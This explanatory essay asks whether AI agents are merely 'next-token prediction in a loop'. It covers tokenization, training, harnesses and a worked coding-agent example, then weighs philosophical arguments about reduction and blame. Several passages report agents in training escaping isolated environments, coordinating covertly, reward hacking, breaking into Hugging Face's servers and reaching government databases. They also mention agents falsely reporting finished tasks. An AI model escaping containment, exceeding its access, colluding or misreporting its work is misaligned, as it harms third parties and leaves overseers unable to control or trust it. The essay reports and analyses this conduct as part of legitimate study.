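# Are AI agents "just next-token prediction in a loop"? The reductive claim and the case for system-level explanation

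## How an AI agent works, and what the phrase "next-token prediction in a loop" claims

An AI agent combines a large language model with ordinary software, so that the model's text can trigger actions such as running a program, searching the web or editing a file. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The surrounding software, called the harness, repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's text, and adds the results to the text for the next call. The programmer Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter and, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

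Critics often describe agents as "just next-token prediction in a loop". They mean that an agent's behaviour is nothing beyond a model's predictions, steered by prompts, context and routing. Others accept this as a list of parts but hold that it explains little about the whole, much as a list of a city's organisms explains little about the city. A third group does not object in principle to system-level explanations but asks for measurements before anyone claims that something new has emerged. The argument is hard to follow partly because the phrase can refer to training, output, internal computation or the entire system, and only some of these claims are plain engineering.

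### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the examples "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary, the full list of tokens, before they train the model. They usually build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side. According to *LABOR-LLM* (2024), popular commercial models have vocabularies of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000. A program called a tokenizer translates between text and tokens, representing each token as a number. Willison's *How coding agents work* shows one turning "the cat sat on the" into a list that begins 3086, 9059, 10139.

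*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of Germany is", after which a model should predict "Berlin". The network actually outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, rather than a single word, and these probabilities sum to 1. "Berlin" might get 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread over "a", "the", "located" and tens of thousands of other tokens.

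A separate piece of code then picks one token, a step called sampling. The simplest rule, greedy selection, always takes the most probable token. Other rules draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, three candidates with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up at about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the output becomes more predictable. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, insists on distinguishing the distribution a model has learned from any one sample of it. The cautious "assistant voice" that users know comes in part from low temperature and long instructions, which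 a product's operator can change without changing the network.

Once the code has picked a token, it adds the token to the text and the network computes new probabilities. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds of this. "In a loop" can refer either to this small loop or to the agent's larger loop, in which the harness runs a tool and calls the model again.

The chain rule of probability connects single tokens to whole texts. In words, the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. In symbols, for a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ:

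P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a short answer, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

This identity holds for every distribution over texts, whatever produced them, which is why some philosophers reply that one could describe any human writer the same way. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) concludes from it that generating a document by repeated next-token prediction is statistically equivalent to generating the full document. The equivalence does not show whether a given network has learned good probabilities. The paper also proves that if a test of a certain kind can tell a model's longer continuations from real ones, the model's error at predicting single tokens can still be reduced. A model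 that predicts single tokens well enough must therefore also produce longer continuations that tests of that kind cannot tell from real ones.

### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, developers show the network a large body of existing text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its computations, so that it gives higher probability to the token that came next. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token was "Berlin" and the network gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the network gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole body of text.

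*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two procedures that are both called next-token prediction. During training the network always receives the true preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. During generation it receives its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

Post-training then changes the same weights. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model still learns to predict existing text, but the text is selected examples of an instruction followed by a good response. They then train the model on ratings or rewards. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (Summer 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version that made ChatGPT possible. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network learns from these comparisons to predict how satisfied a person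 would be with a response. The developers then adjust the language model's weights to raise that predicted score.

For agents, the reward can come from an automated check instead of a person's preference. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, describes the procedure in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The agent attempts a whole task, and a program scores the attempt, for instance by whether software tests pass. The training program then updates the weights using many such attempts.

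Pretraining raises the probability of texts that already exist, whereas reward training raises the average score of texts that the model itself produces. Suppose that in public code seven programmers in ten repair a certain fault in a way that breaks in a rare case. A perfect forecaster of existing code would give that bad repair a probability of 0.7. If the developers reward only runs that pass a test for the rare case, training pushes the model's probability for the bad repair towards zero, even though the existing code hasn't changed. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but that probability no longer estimates how often people write the token in such a place. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of taking each possible action in a given situation.

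The New Atlantis reported that post-training usually made small adjustments to a model's weights, and expected the gap between models and internet text to widen as developers used more reinforcement learning. Even small adjustments can have noticeable effects. In the magazine's example, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 90 per cent on a microeconomics exam before human-feedback training and 77 per cent after it, though the two versions did about equally well over a wide range of tests. Lin warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter over a neutral core. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, whose political censorship is partly built into those weights. The official app adds separate filters that interrupt or overwrite replies.

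### Context and harness

The weights stay fixed after training, and a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Any information about the current task that it uses must therefore be in the context, which is all the text it receives in that call (instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and retrieved notes). Even with an ordinary chatbot, Willison explains, the software resends the entire conversation each time the user types a new line, and the model continues it. The context window is the maximum number of tokens for one call, including the model's output.

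Lin distinguishes three places where an agent can hold information. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training text, and the context holds the current task. The rest is in files, logs and databases outside the model, and the harness must copy any of it into the context before the model can use it.

Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory rules, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Others call everything except the model the harness, as this report does. A harness also handles routing, which means using rules to decide which model, tool or agent receives a piece of text. A simple rule might send a weather request to the weather service. Another might hand a subtask to a second agent, which has its own instructions and returns only a result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the developer of the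 Claude models, states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

### One task from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents what happens at each call in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The following task is invented but follows the same structure.

A shop's software has a function that should take a percentage off a price. A test checks that 15 per cent off 200 gives 170, but the function returns 185, so the test fails. The user types one line asking the agent to fix it. Before first calling the model, the harness surrounds that line with much more text: a system message, descriptions of the available tools, general instructions, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The only tool needed here is a shell, a program that carries out typed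 commands.

| Call | Added to the context since the previous call | What the model writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything listed above, ending with the user's line | Some reasoning, then a request to run the test | Runs the test and captures the result: expected 170, got 185 |
| 2 | The reasoning, the request and the test result | A request to show the file with the function | Reads the file, which contains `return price - percent` |
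| 3 | The request and the file's text | A request to replace that line with `return price * (100 - percent) / 100` | Changes the file on the disk and records that no error occurred |
| 4 | The request and the record of the change | A request to run the test again | Runs the test and captures the result: 1 passed |
| 5 | The request and the new test result | A message telling the user what was wrong and that the test now passes | Finds no tool request, shows the message and ends the loop |

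The context only grows. At call 5 the model receives everything from calls 1 to 4 again, plus the latest result.

A tool request is itself text. The first one would look roughly like this:

`{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "pytest test_pricing.py", "workdir": "/home/ana/shop"}}`

The model produces these characters token by token, the same way it produces prose. Nothing on the user's computer changes until the harness recognises the request, checks it against the permissions and starts the test program. The harness then collects the program's output and appends it to the context.

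The learned network only turns a context into probabilities. Ordinary code splits the text into tokens, draws each token from the probabilities, runs the commands and assembles the next context. The harness contains nothing about discounts. The choice to run the test before reading the file, the choice of file and the corrected formula all come from tokens that the network gave high probability. The test results come from the computer running the shop's code, and neither the model nor the harness could have determined them in advance.

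The harness and the model both help determine when the loop stops. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an explainer for programmers, lists deciding when the loop is done as one of the harness's jobs, while Bolin writes that the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. These accounts are compatible because the harness applies the rule "end when there is no tool request" in ordinary code, but whether a request appears depends on what the model writes. Many harnesses also stop the loop after a set number of steps or a set cost, whatever the model writes.

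Real tasks run longer than five calls. Bolin mentions that the model could make hundreds of tool requests in response to a single message, enough to fill the context window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list. In an early version, the model wrote a summary in plain words. The list now includes an encrypted item that users cannot read.

The loop can be very small. The central code of *mini-swe-agent*, a programming agent from a Princeton and Stanford team, is about 100 lines of Python. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a programmer's reading of that code, reports that the agent gives the model only a shell and searches the model's reply for commands. The team reports that the agent solves more than 74 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. OpenAI concluded in February 2026, after an audit, that this benchmark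 was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, so the score is poor evidence of how good the agent is. But it does show that a useful agent needs very little code around the model.

The final message in the example is also only text, and it could be false. Anthropic's guide therefore distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world when the agent finished. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the shop example, the outcome is a changed file, and anyone can check it by running the test.

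### Four statements in one phrase

As a description of training, "next-token prediction" is true of pretraining but incomplete for the models inside current agents, which developers also train on ratings and rewards. Both sides can accept this, but how much of an agent's behaviour comes from each stage remains an open question. The New Atlantis judged in 2024 that language models were still largely representations of the internet, but expected this description to become less and less useful.

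The phrase correctly describes the form of the output for models that generate text one token after another, as most publicly released ones do. It applies to the shell command and the corrected formula in the example as much as to the closing message. Lin, who objects to the word "just", agrees that every model call in a tool-using loop still consists of next-token prediction. But this is a weak claim, because the chain rule allows any distribution over texts, from gibberish to flawless proofs, to be written as a sequence of next-token probabilities.

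To turn the context into probabilities for the next token, the network does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Nobody doubts this, but people disagree about what the arithmetic amounts to. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that such models compute statistics over the words of their training text and lack models of the world. In the same year Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The training objective and the output format can't settle this, because neither specifies what happens inside the network. An early result from OpenAI shows why people looked there. In 2017 the researcher Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that it had also learned to tell angry reviews from happy ones, which nobody had designed it to do. This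 was only one learned feature in one old model, and it falls far short of a model of the world.

The claim that language models predict the next token is easily confused with the claim that they are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without regard to meaning. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), a short philosophical paper, distinguishes the two. The second claim would follow from the first only if predicting words required ignoring what they mean, and that needs a separate argument.

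Finally, the phrase can describe the whole agent. An agent contains a model, a harness, tools and stored files. The model's part in each call is to predict tokens, and the same model can behave differently in a different harness. "Next-token prediction in a loop" is a fair abbreviation for this list of parts, as long as we remember that the loop includes programs that do no predicting. Engineers use nearly the same words without hostility. A meme from 2023 that Willison reproduces defines an agent as "An LLM in a loop with an objective". The critics' version adds "just", or "nothing beyond", which turns the list into a claim that someone who knows the model, the prompts, the context and the routing has everything needed to explain what the agent does. This is the claim that critics of agents set out to defend, and no diagram of the loop can establish or refute it.

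## The case that agents are only prediction, prompts and routing

The reductive claim starts from the fact, which few engineers dispute, that language models predict the next token. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, asks whether a model that solves reasoning problems absent from its training text must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction. He replies that it is "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve such problems, even if unreliably.

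Suppose a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the user has really asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the vast public body of English text. The model performs the same kind of computation when it completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", even though it matters a great deal to the user that the Moon is real and the Shire is fictional.

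Prediction can also produce text that is not in the training data. Shanahan gives a prompt with two finished lines, "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", and an unfinished third, "crick, crack ->". The most likely continuation is "cruck", even if nobody has written that line before. Human text is full of examples that follow a rule, so a large model can plausibly learn to continue such patterns in general, including the pattern of a step-by-step argument, though the continuation is not guaranteed to be logically valid. Under this version of the reductive claim, agents can do more than copy, but their surprising abilities are not evidence of an extra ingredient, because prediction over a rich enough distribution can do surprising things.

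Post-training changes little in this account. Shanahan invents a divisive politician, Boris Frump, and the prompt "Boris Frump is a". Before training on human feedback, the model might continue with a compliment or an insult. Afterwards it might write "a well-known politician", because the training favors likely words that raters would also approve of. He calls the result a "slightly skewed" model of human language. This account fits training on people's ratings better than training on automated checks.

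Shanahan does not hold the reductive claim. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he complains that readers took his earlier paper for reductionism, and he regrets writing that tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction when "cast as" would have been better. He was warning against careless use of words such as "belief". The bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. He finds talk of belief gradually more appropriate as engineers add images, web access, running code or a robot body, because such a system can find something out and change what it does, whereas a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water. Critics can use the engineering fact Shanahan describes, but they need further arguments to conclude that an agent is nothing beyond it.

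### Pipelines and flocks

Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) apply the deflationary view to agents in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, a response to excitement about Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. They describe agents as "engineering pipelines" that give a language model access to more of a user's system, such as the command line, so that the model's output can launch other programs. They see nothing breathtaking in this, and accuse enthusiasts of reading sentience into it.

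Ten days later, Salvaggio (2026) extended the term "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had applied to language models in 2021. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, he describes an agentic system as a "stochastic flock" of language models stacked so that their outputs interact. He compares it to high-frequency trading programs, except that it produces code and language.

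Salvaggio acknowledges that agents are useful. They write code to solve a problem and keep rewriting it until it works, and he tells fellow critics not to mistake jokes about model errors for users' everyday experience. He also points out that systems that didn't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job. The reductive claim does not depend on agents failing, though the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that errors accumulate as a model generates text. Salvaggio's image also allows for effects that come from combining parts. He expects errors in an agentic system to build up unnoticed until something breaks, a process that depends on how the system's parts are connected.

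The debate intensified again in September 2026. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing in isolated environments had found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's servers. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents were involved and that roughly 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described this as the rise and fall of agent "civilizations". Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* (2026) objected that we credit agents with human autonomy and intent when "all they are really doing is running tool calls in a loop".

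These writers argue informally, and not all for the same conclusion. They rely mainly on four arguments.

### Parsimony

1. A network that predicts tokens, together with ordinary code that calls it, runs tools and assembles the context, produces everything an agent does.
2. A good explanation leaves out whatever it can do without.

Conclusion: goals, personalities and other properties of "the agent" add nothing to the explanation.

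The argument is most persuasive against descriptions that attribute human feelings and motives to agents. Patel wrote of frustration that the agents "felt" and of agents that "sacrificed" themselves, and he quoted one agent's log containing the words "Emotional check". Olson finds no evidence that the agent experienced emotion or grasped mortality. She prefers the findings of OpenAI's own investigation, which pointed to unauthorized communication, extreme persistence on difficult tasks and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

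In *The AI Illusion*, the speech-technology researcher Roberto Pieraccini (2026) makes a similar point about engineering. He describes a test in which a system had to plan a trip by searching for flights and hotels, respecting budgets and dates, and putting together an itinerary. He compared one agent with several arrangements of cooperating agents that had the same tools. When they used the same amount of computation, the single agent did as well as the groups. He also found that some components that engineers call agents, such as a step that checks whether a date falls within a range, work better as a few lines of ordinary code. He had not yet published the details, and a test on one kind of task can't show that groups never help. He also lists good reasons to split work between agents, such as having a checker that does not share the first agent's context. Pieraccini does not side with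 the "stochastic parrots" critics, since he considers language models one of the most remarkable achievements in computing.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) offers the best recent objection to parsimony. He grants that the facts of the Hugging Face attack fit both the claim that the agents decided to work together and the claim that training data had conditioned algorithms to take certain actions. But he argues that someone who thinks of agents as broadly human-like would expect them to divide into planners and executors, help the group at no immediate benefit to themselves, and quarrel over whether to take part. If they thought of agents as computer programs, they would have to construct a new explanation for each behavior. Goedecke does not claim that agents have feelings. People say that Amazon "wants" something without supposing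 that the company has a mind, and the phrase helps them predict what Amazon will do.

A defender of the reductive claim can reply that the human-like view would have fitted almost any outcome unless it specified in advance which agents would sacrifice themselves and which would refuse to cooperate. Humans do both, and Goedecke counts both as support for the view. Training offers a more specific explanation that doesn't require comradeship among the agents. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, OpenAI wiped the agents' communication channels between the training and testing phases. The agents rebuilt the coordination from scratch because training had reinforced it.

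But Mint's deflationary version still describes whole agents rather than tokens. Reward hacking, persistence and coordination are patterns in what whole agents do over many steps, and the description of agents optimising "in service of the goal they were tasked to pursue" still uses the word "goal". Parsimony is a good reason to drop claims about emotion for which there is no evidence, but a much weaker reason to drop every description of the whole. Some philosophers would add that a complete list of parts can still leave the behaviour unexplained.

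### Human text in, human-like text out

1. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing, including online conversation.
2. When such a model receives the beginning of a familiar kind of text, it continues in the same kind.

Conclusion: training already explains the human-like output of agents, which is therefore no evidence of intelligence or autonomy.

Muldowney and colleagues use this argument against Moltbook. Chatbots learn from a great deal of conversation, so they frequently write "I" and "me". It is also unsurprising that a chatbot trained partly on Reddit writes text that looks like Reddit replies when it is given text that looks like Reddit. Muldowney and colleagues call exchanges between agents "at best interactive fiction" and say that emergence "may very well be in the eye of the beholder".

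The argument explains the tone of an agent's writing well. Human writing is full of conspiracies, doomed missions and noble sacrifices, so a model trained on it has plenty to draw on when it writes a log entry about sacrifice. The entry is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything like a feeling.

Goedecke starts from the same premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects models to act in human-like ways by default, because developers train them on human text and then deliberately train assistants to have a personality. A plot remains fiction when a chatbot only talks, but an agent's text may include commands that the harness carries out, so a model that continues a story about breaking into a server may actually break into one. "Interactive fiction" is therefore a poor name for a command that changes someone else's files, though it fairly describes a forum post.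 The "pipeline" description from Muldowney and colleagues already includes this link from text to action.

OpenAI also trained these agents on rewards, so human text is only part of what shaped them. The coordination that Social Europe describes came back after the wipe because training runs had reinforced it, and text from Reddit alone would not explain its return.

Defenders of the reductive claim can answer that people also chose the rewards, so an agent's behaviour still comes entirely from what its developers fed it and scored it on. That is plausible, but it changes the argument. Anyone can explain an agent's behaviour by saying it was trained on human text, without studying that particular agent. Once the explanation adds that the agent was then rewarded on thousands of tasks and connected to certain tools, someone has to find out what the rewards taught it. The origin of an agent's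 output therefore weakens inferences from its human-like tone, but does not show that there is nothing more to learn about how the agent behaves. Philosophers also object more generally that where a capacity came from does not settle what it now is.

### Change the instructions, change the agent

1. A model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent's role, its current task and its earlier commitments reach the model as text in the context.
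2. Changing that text changes how the agent behaves, sometimes drastically.

Conclusion: the agent's apparent personality and goals belong to the text and to whoever writes it. No lasting entity has them.

The invented shop agent from the previous section shows why this view is attractive. If the operator had added "Report faults but never change files" to its instructions, a well-trained model would have written a report at the third call and left the file alone. A user might call one agent bold and the other cautious, although their weights are identical. In a plainer example from Shanahan, the operator of a question-answering system puts a hidden passage before each question that introduces the speaker as "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", so the character the user meets is written into the prompt.

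*Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) gives the fullest version of this case. To count something as an agent, they argue, an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it again later. Language models make both difficult because they store no record of past exchanges, draw their output partly at random, can respond very differently to small changes in wording, and receive everything about the world as tokens. In the simplest case, where a model is called repeatedly without any history, an observer has no clear way to separate the agent from the model or from the user's prompt. Supplying the history helps, but any apparent persistence then depends on how somebody selects and summarises earlier text. If the summary omits a decision, the agent may reverse it.

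*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that the text describing an agent's identity competes with task instructions, user queries and retrieved documents. A rule can be in the context and still have no effect, and rewording a rule can make the system treat it as a different one.

One objection is that this describes only the model, and an agent is more than its model. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) accepts the same list of parts and calls the model "a stateless inference engine". But the loop around the model accumulates state, so the effects of earlier steps persist. In the shop example, the corrected file would still be on the disk even if the harness deleted the whole conversation. Similarly, a computer can remember things even though its processor depends on separate memory.

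A second objection is that an agent's behaviour also depends on the model's weights. Given identical instructions, one model may check its work and another may not, and the prompt can't explain the difference. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports that developers have begun to train models to verify their work and recover from errors, and describes this as a sign that some agent-like behaviour may be moving from the harness into the model. The second premise shows that prompts are one cause of an agent's behaviour, but not that the behaviour has no lasting cause.

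The critics' best reply is that the stored state is fragile. It consists largely of text and files that an operator can cut, reorder or replace, so "the same agent" may be whatever the operator decides to keep. Critics can also count trained habits as "prediction", although the word then covers much more than estimating what people would write. Perrier and Bennett do not conclude that agent-level description is empty. They concede that recognisably agentic behaviour appears only at the scale of outputs and surrounding software, and cannot be reliably identified in the network's internal activity. But they also ask developers to measure how stable an agent is before, during and after deployment, which they would have no reason to do if they thought the whole agent was not worth describing.

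### Who gets the blame

1. Firms decide how to train an agent, what it may access and when to release it.
2. Software cannot answer for harm in the way that a person or a firm can.
3. Talk of agents that act, decide or "go rogue" moves blame from the firm to the software.

Conclusion: people should describe agents as products that firms build and operate.

This became the critics' main theme in autumn 2026. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) advised journalists how to avoid hyping the supposed humanity of machines. Olson complained that Patel's story distracted from OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs it had seen months earlier.

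Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, makes the most specific charge, which is against OpenAI. The company had reported that agents accessed outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing to complete assigned tasks. An agent is rogue only if it breaks a restriction, and Higgins infers from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had not restricted these agents from accessing the databases. If so, the failure was OpenAI's. The evidence for this inference is thin, and the argument is harder to apply to the Hugging Face attack, where the agents did break out of isolated environments.

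Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, provide a theory for the accountability argument. They argue that agency is a status people confer on one another, and occasionally on other things, in social interaction, rather than a quantity inside an individual. Drawing on anthropological work, they divide this status into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having rights to act and having duties. They checked six definitions of software agents from the 1990s against these criteria and found any element of accountability in only one, Cristiano Castelfranchi's, which included duties towards other agents.

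They fear "agency washing", in which a corporation avoids liability by attributing an action to its AI agent. As a remedy, they favour licensing, where a public authority decides what a system may do and under what conditions. California has already granted and revoked such permission for self-driving cars.

This theory is hard to reconcile with the reductive claim, though critics could use both against the same companies. If agency depends on how people and institutions treat a system, listing the system's parts cannot show that it lacks agency. Timaite and Castelle expect AI agency to become a coherent idea only when people or laws consistently hold such systems to account. They find little sign of that today but do not rule it out.

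The third premise is the weakest, because calling a system an agent does not by itself excuse its owner. Under vicarious liability, one party is legally responsible for what another does, as an employer is for an employee who drives carelessly at work. A court can hold the employer liable while accepting that the employee chose to speed. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite legal scholars who think this doctrine still works for an AI agent that has no money of its own to pay damages. They also cite experiments suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for another human to hold responsible, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, *The Nation*, 2026) treats reports of AI's destructive power as grounds for fear and concludes that governments should regulate aggressively.

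The critics can reply that the law may not reach a firm even when it can. Timaite and Castelle expect researchers, critics and corporate lawyers to fight over blame when agents fail, and a public that thinks of rebellious machines may ask fewer questions about the people who ran them. That worry is reasonable, but these writers do not measure how much the wording matters. Showing that a firm was careless may also require describing the whole system, since saying only that a model predicted tokens would be of little use in court. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, for example, has to explain how agents in isolated environments came to communicate and why nobody stopped them.

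Even if all its premises were true, this argument would be about how people should speak. It could justify avoiding the word "agent" in headlines, but it would not show whether the reductive claim is correct.

### Two neighbouring claims

Critics who make the reductive claim often add that language models do not understand what they write. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued against claims of understanding in 2020. Shanahan draws on their work to argue that a simple question-answering system has no communicative intent. A person who tells a friend that Burundi is south of Rwanda means to inform her and has some idea of what she already knows, while the system has no such intention or idea. The "stochastic parrots" paper of 2021 makes similar criticisms, though it also warned about the costs of ever larger models.

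Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that a model passing the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that saying it knows the law is a further inference. He grants that the difference matters less for code, which either runs or doesn't, than for consoling a lonely person, who needs more than words.

Neither claim implies the other. Trading programs understand nothing about companies, yet a market full of them can crash in ways that depend on how they react to one another, so explaining the crash requires describing the market. Conversely, someone could hold that agents are only token prediction and still agree with Sutskever that predicting tokens well takes understanding. Some writers reject the parrot label without accepting the strongest claims for the models. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024)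 calls current models "surely more than" stochastic parrots, but finds little evidence that could justify taking their statements about their own consciousness seriously.

The other related claim is that agents have no goals of their own. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) distinguish "agentic" systems, whose competence lies in workflows engineers built around them, from "agentive" systems, whose abilities arise from within. They hold that genuine agency requires goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning to all be inside the system. An ordinary deployed agent's weights stay fixed, but in a passage Downes (2026) quotes, Xing, Deng and Hou call for an agent that keeps changing its own weights, using both real experience and experience it simulates with an internal model of the world.

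This argument sounds like the reductive claim because both point to prompts and harnesses, but Xing and colleagues think the missing structures can be built, and they propose a design. They also think it matters where in a system its goals and decisions are located, so they treat the organisation of the whole as worth explaining.

An essay in Social Europe connects agents' lack of goals to accountability. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals and proposes refusal as a simple test. It interprets the Hugging Face attack as obedience, because the agents broke out of their containment to complete the tasks that OpenAI had set. A minority of agents refused to join the attack, calling it unethical, but they also described it as outside the scope of their task, so their refusal is compatible with obedience too. The essay concludes that if these systems cannot originate goals,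 responsibility stays with the people who define those goals. That conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't need the premise, since employers can be liable for their employees' actions even though employees have goals of their own.

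## The case that the description is true but explains little

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, by the philosophers Alex Grzankowski, Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber, accepts that a language model assembles its sentences by prediction but denies that knowing this is enough to explain what the model can do. Its example is a pair of hypothetical models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why they differ.

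A defender of the reductive claim will answer that one model learned from baseball text and the other from baking text. That is a good explanation, but it adds information that "just next-token prediction" leaves out, and sometimes even the training text doesn't explain enough. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that had gone through pretraining only. It continued the sentence with an invented president who had resigned, rather than naming Rutherford B. Hayes. Current assistants answer the question. Piper concludes that post-training produces almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see in AI, while a reader replied under her article that the pretrained model already contains almost all the information. Her comparison can't settle this disagreement,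 because GPT-2 is also far smaller than current models, and neither can the fact that all of these models predict tokens.

### Why stop at tokens?

A reductionist could go further and say that a language model only multiplies and adds numbers, which people read as words. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber ask why "token predictor" is a better description than "number cruncher". They answer by appealing to the model's design history. Developers adjusted the weights according to how well the network predicted tokens, so predicting tokens is its function and arithmetic is the means. But in post-training, developers adjusted the same weights again, according to how well the model answered questions or satisfied its users. If pretraining is a reason to describe the model as predicting tokens rather than doing arithmetic, post-training is the same kind of reason to describe it as answering questions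 or satisfying users.

The three philosophers support this with two household products. Play-Doh first went on sale as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds to suit them, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the philosophers find little evidence that its makers have since changed the basic product to lubricate better, so they still consider it a water displacer that happens to lubricate. On this view, a product's function changes when its makers redesign it for a new use, not merely when people use it differently, and post-training redesigns a language model in this way.

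By this standard, a model straight from pretraining is like WD-40, however well it answers questions. The argument also depends on a theory that defines function by design history, which not every philosopher accepts. A bigger limitation is that a thing's function doesn't explain how it works. Someone can accept that a clock is for telling the time and still insist that gears and a spring explain everything it does. A critic can likewise agree that developers built a model to answer questions and still say that adjusted prediction explains every answer.

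### The comparison with genes

The paper's other argument is about explanation. In the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularised in 1976, natural selection acts only on genes. One difficulty for this view is the selfish genetic element, a stretch of DNA that spreads by copying itself even when the copies disrupt the rest of the genome. Selection among genes favours the element, but selection among whole genomes works against it because organisms with damaged genomes leave fewer offspring. A biologist who follows only the competition among genes will misjudge how far the element spreads.

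David Hull, a philosopher of biology, distinguished replicators from interactors. Replicators, such as genes, pass on their structure in copies. Interactors, such as organisms, deal with the environment, and their success or failure determines which replicators survive. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber suspect that reductionism is tempting in both biology and AI because people assume that explaining how something is built explains everything about it. A model builds a paragraph by predicting tokens, but to produce one that answers a question, it must have learned something about how such a paragraph is organised.

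The paper also makes a formal comparison between reinforcement learning and natural selection. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a learner tries responses at random, and each success increases the weight on that response. This process looks like natural selection if the weights stand for the shares of different types in a population and the successes for offspring. The comparison fits reward training better than pretraining, where the network receives the correct token every time instead of trying out responses. The gene's-eye view also has more defenders among biologists than the paper suggests.

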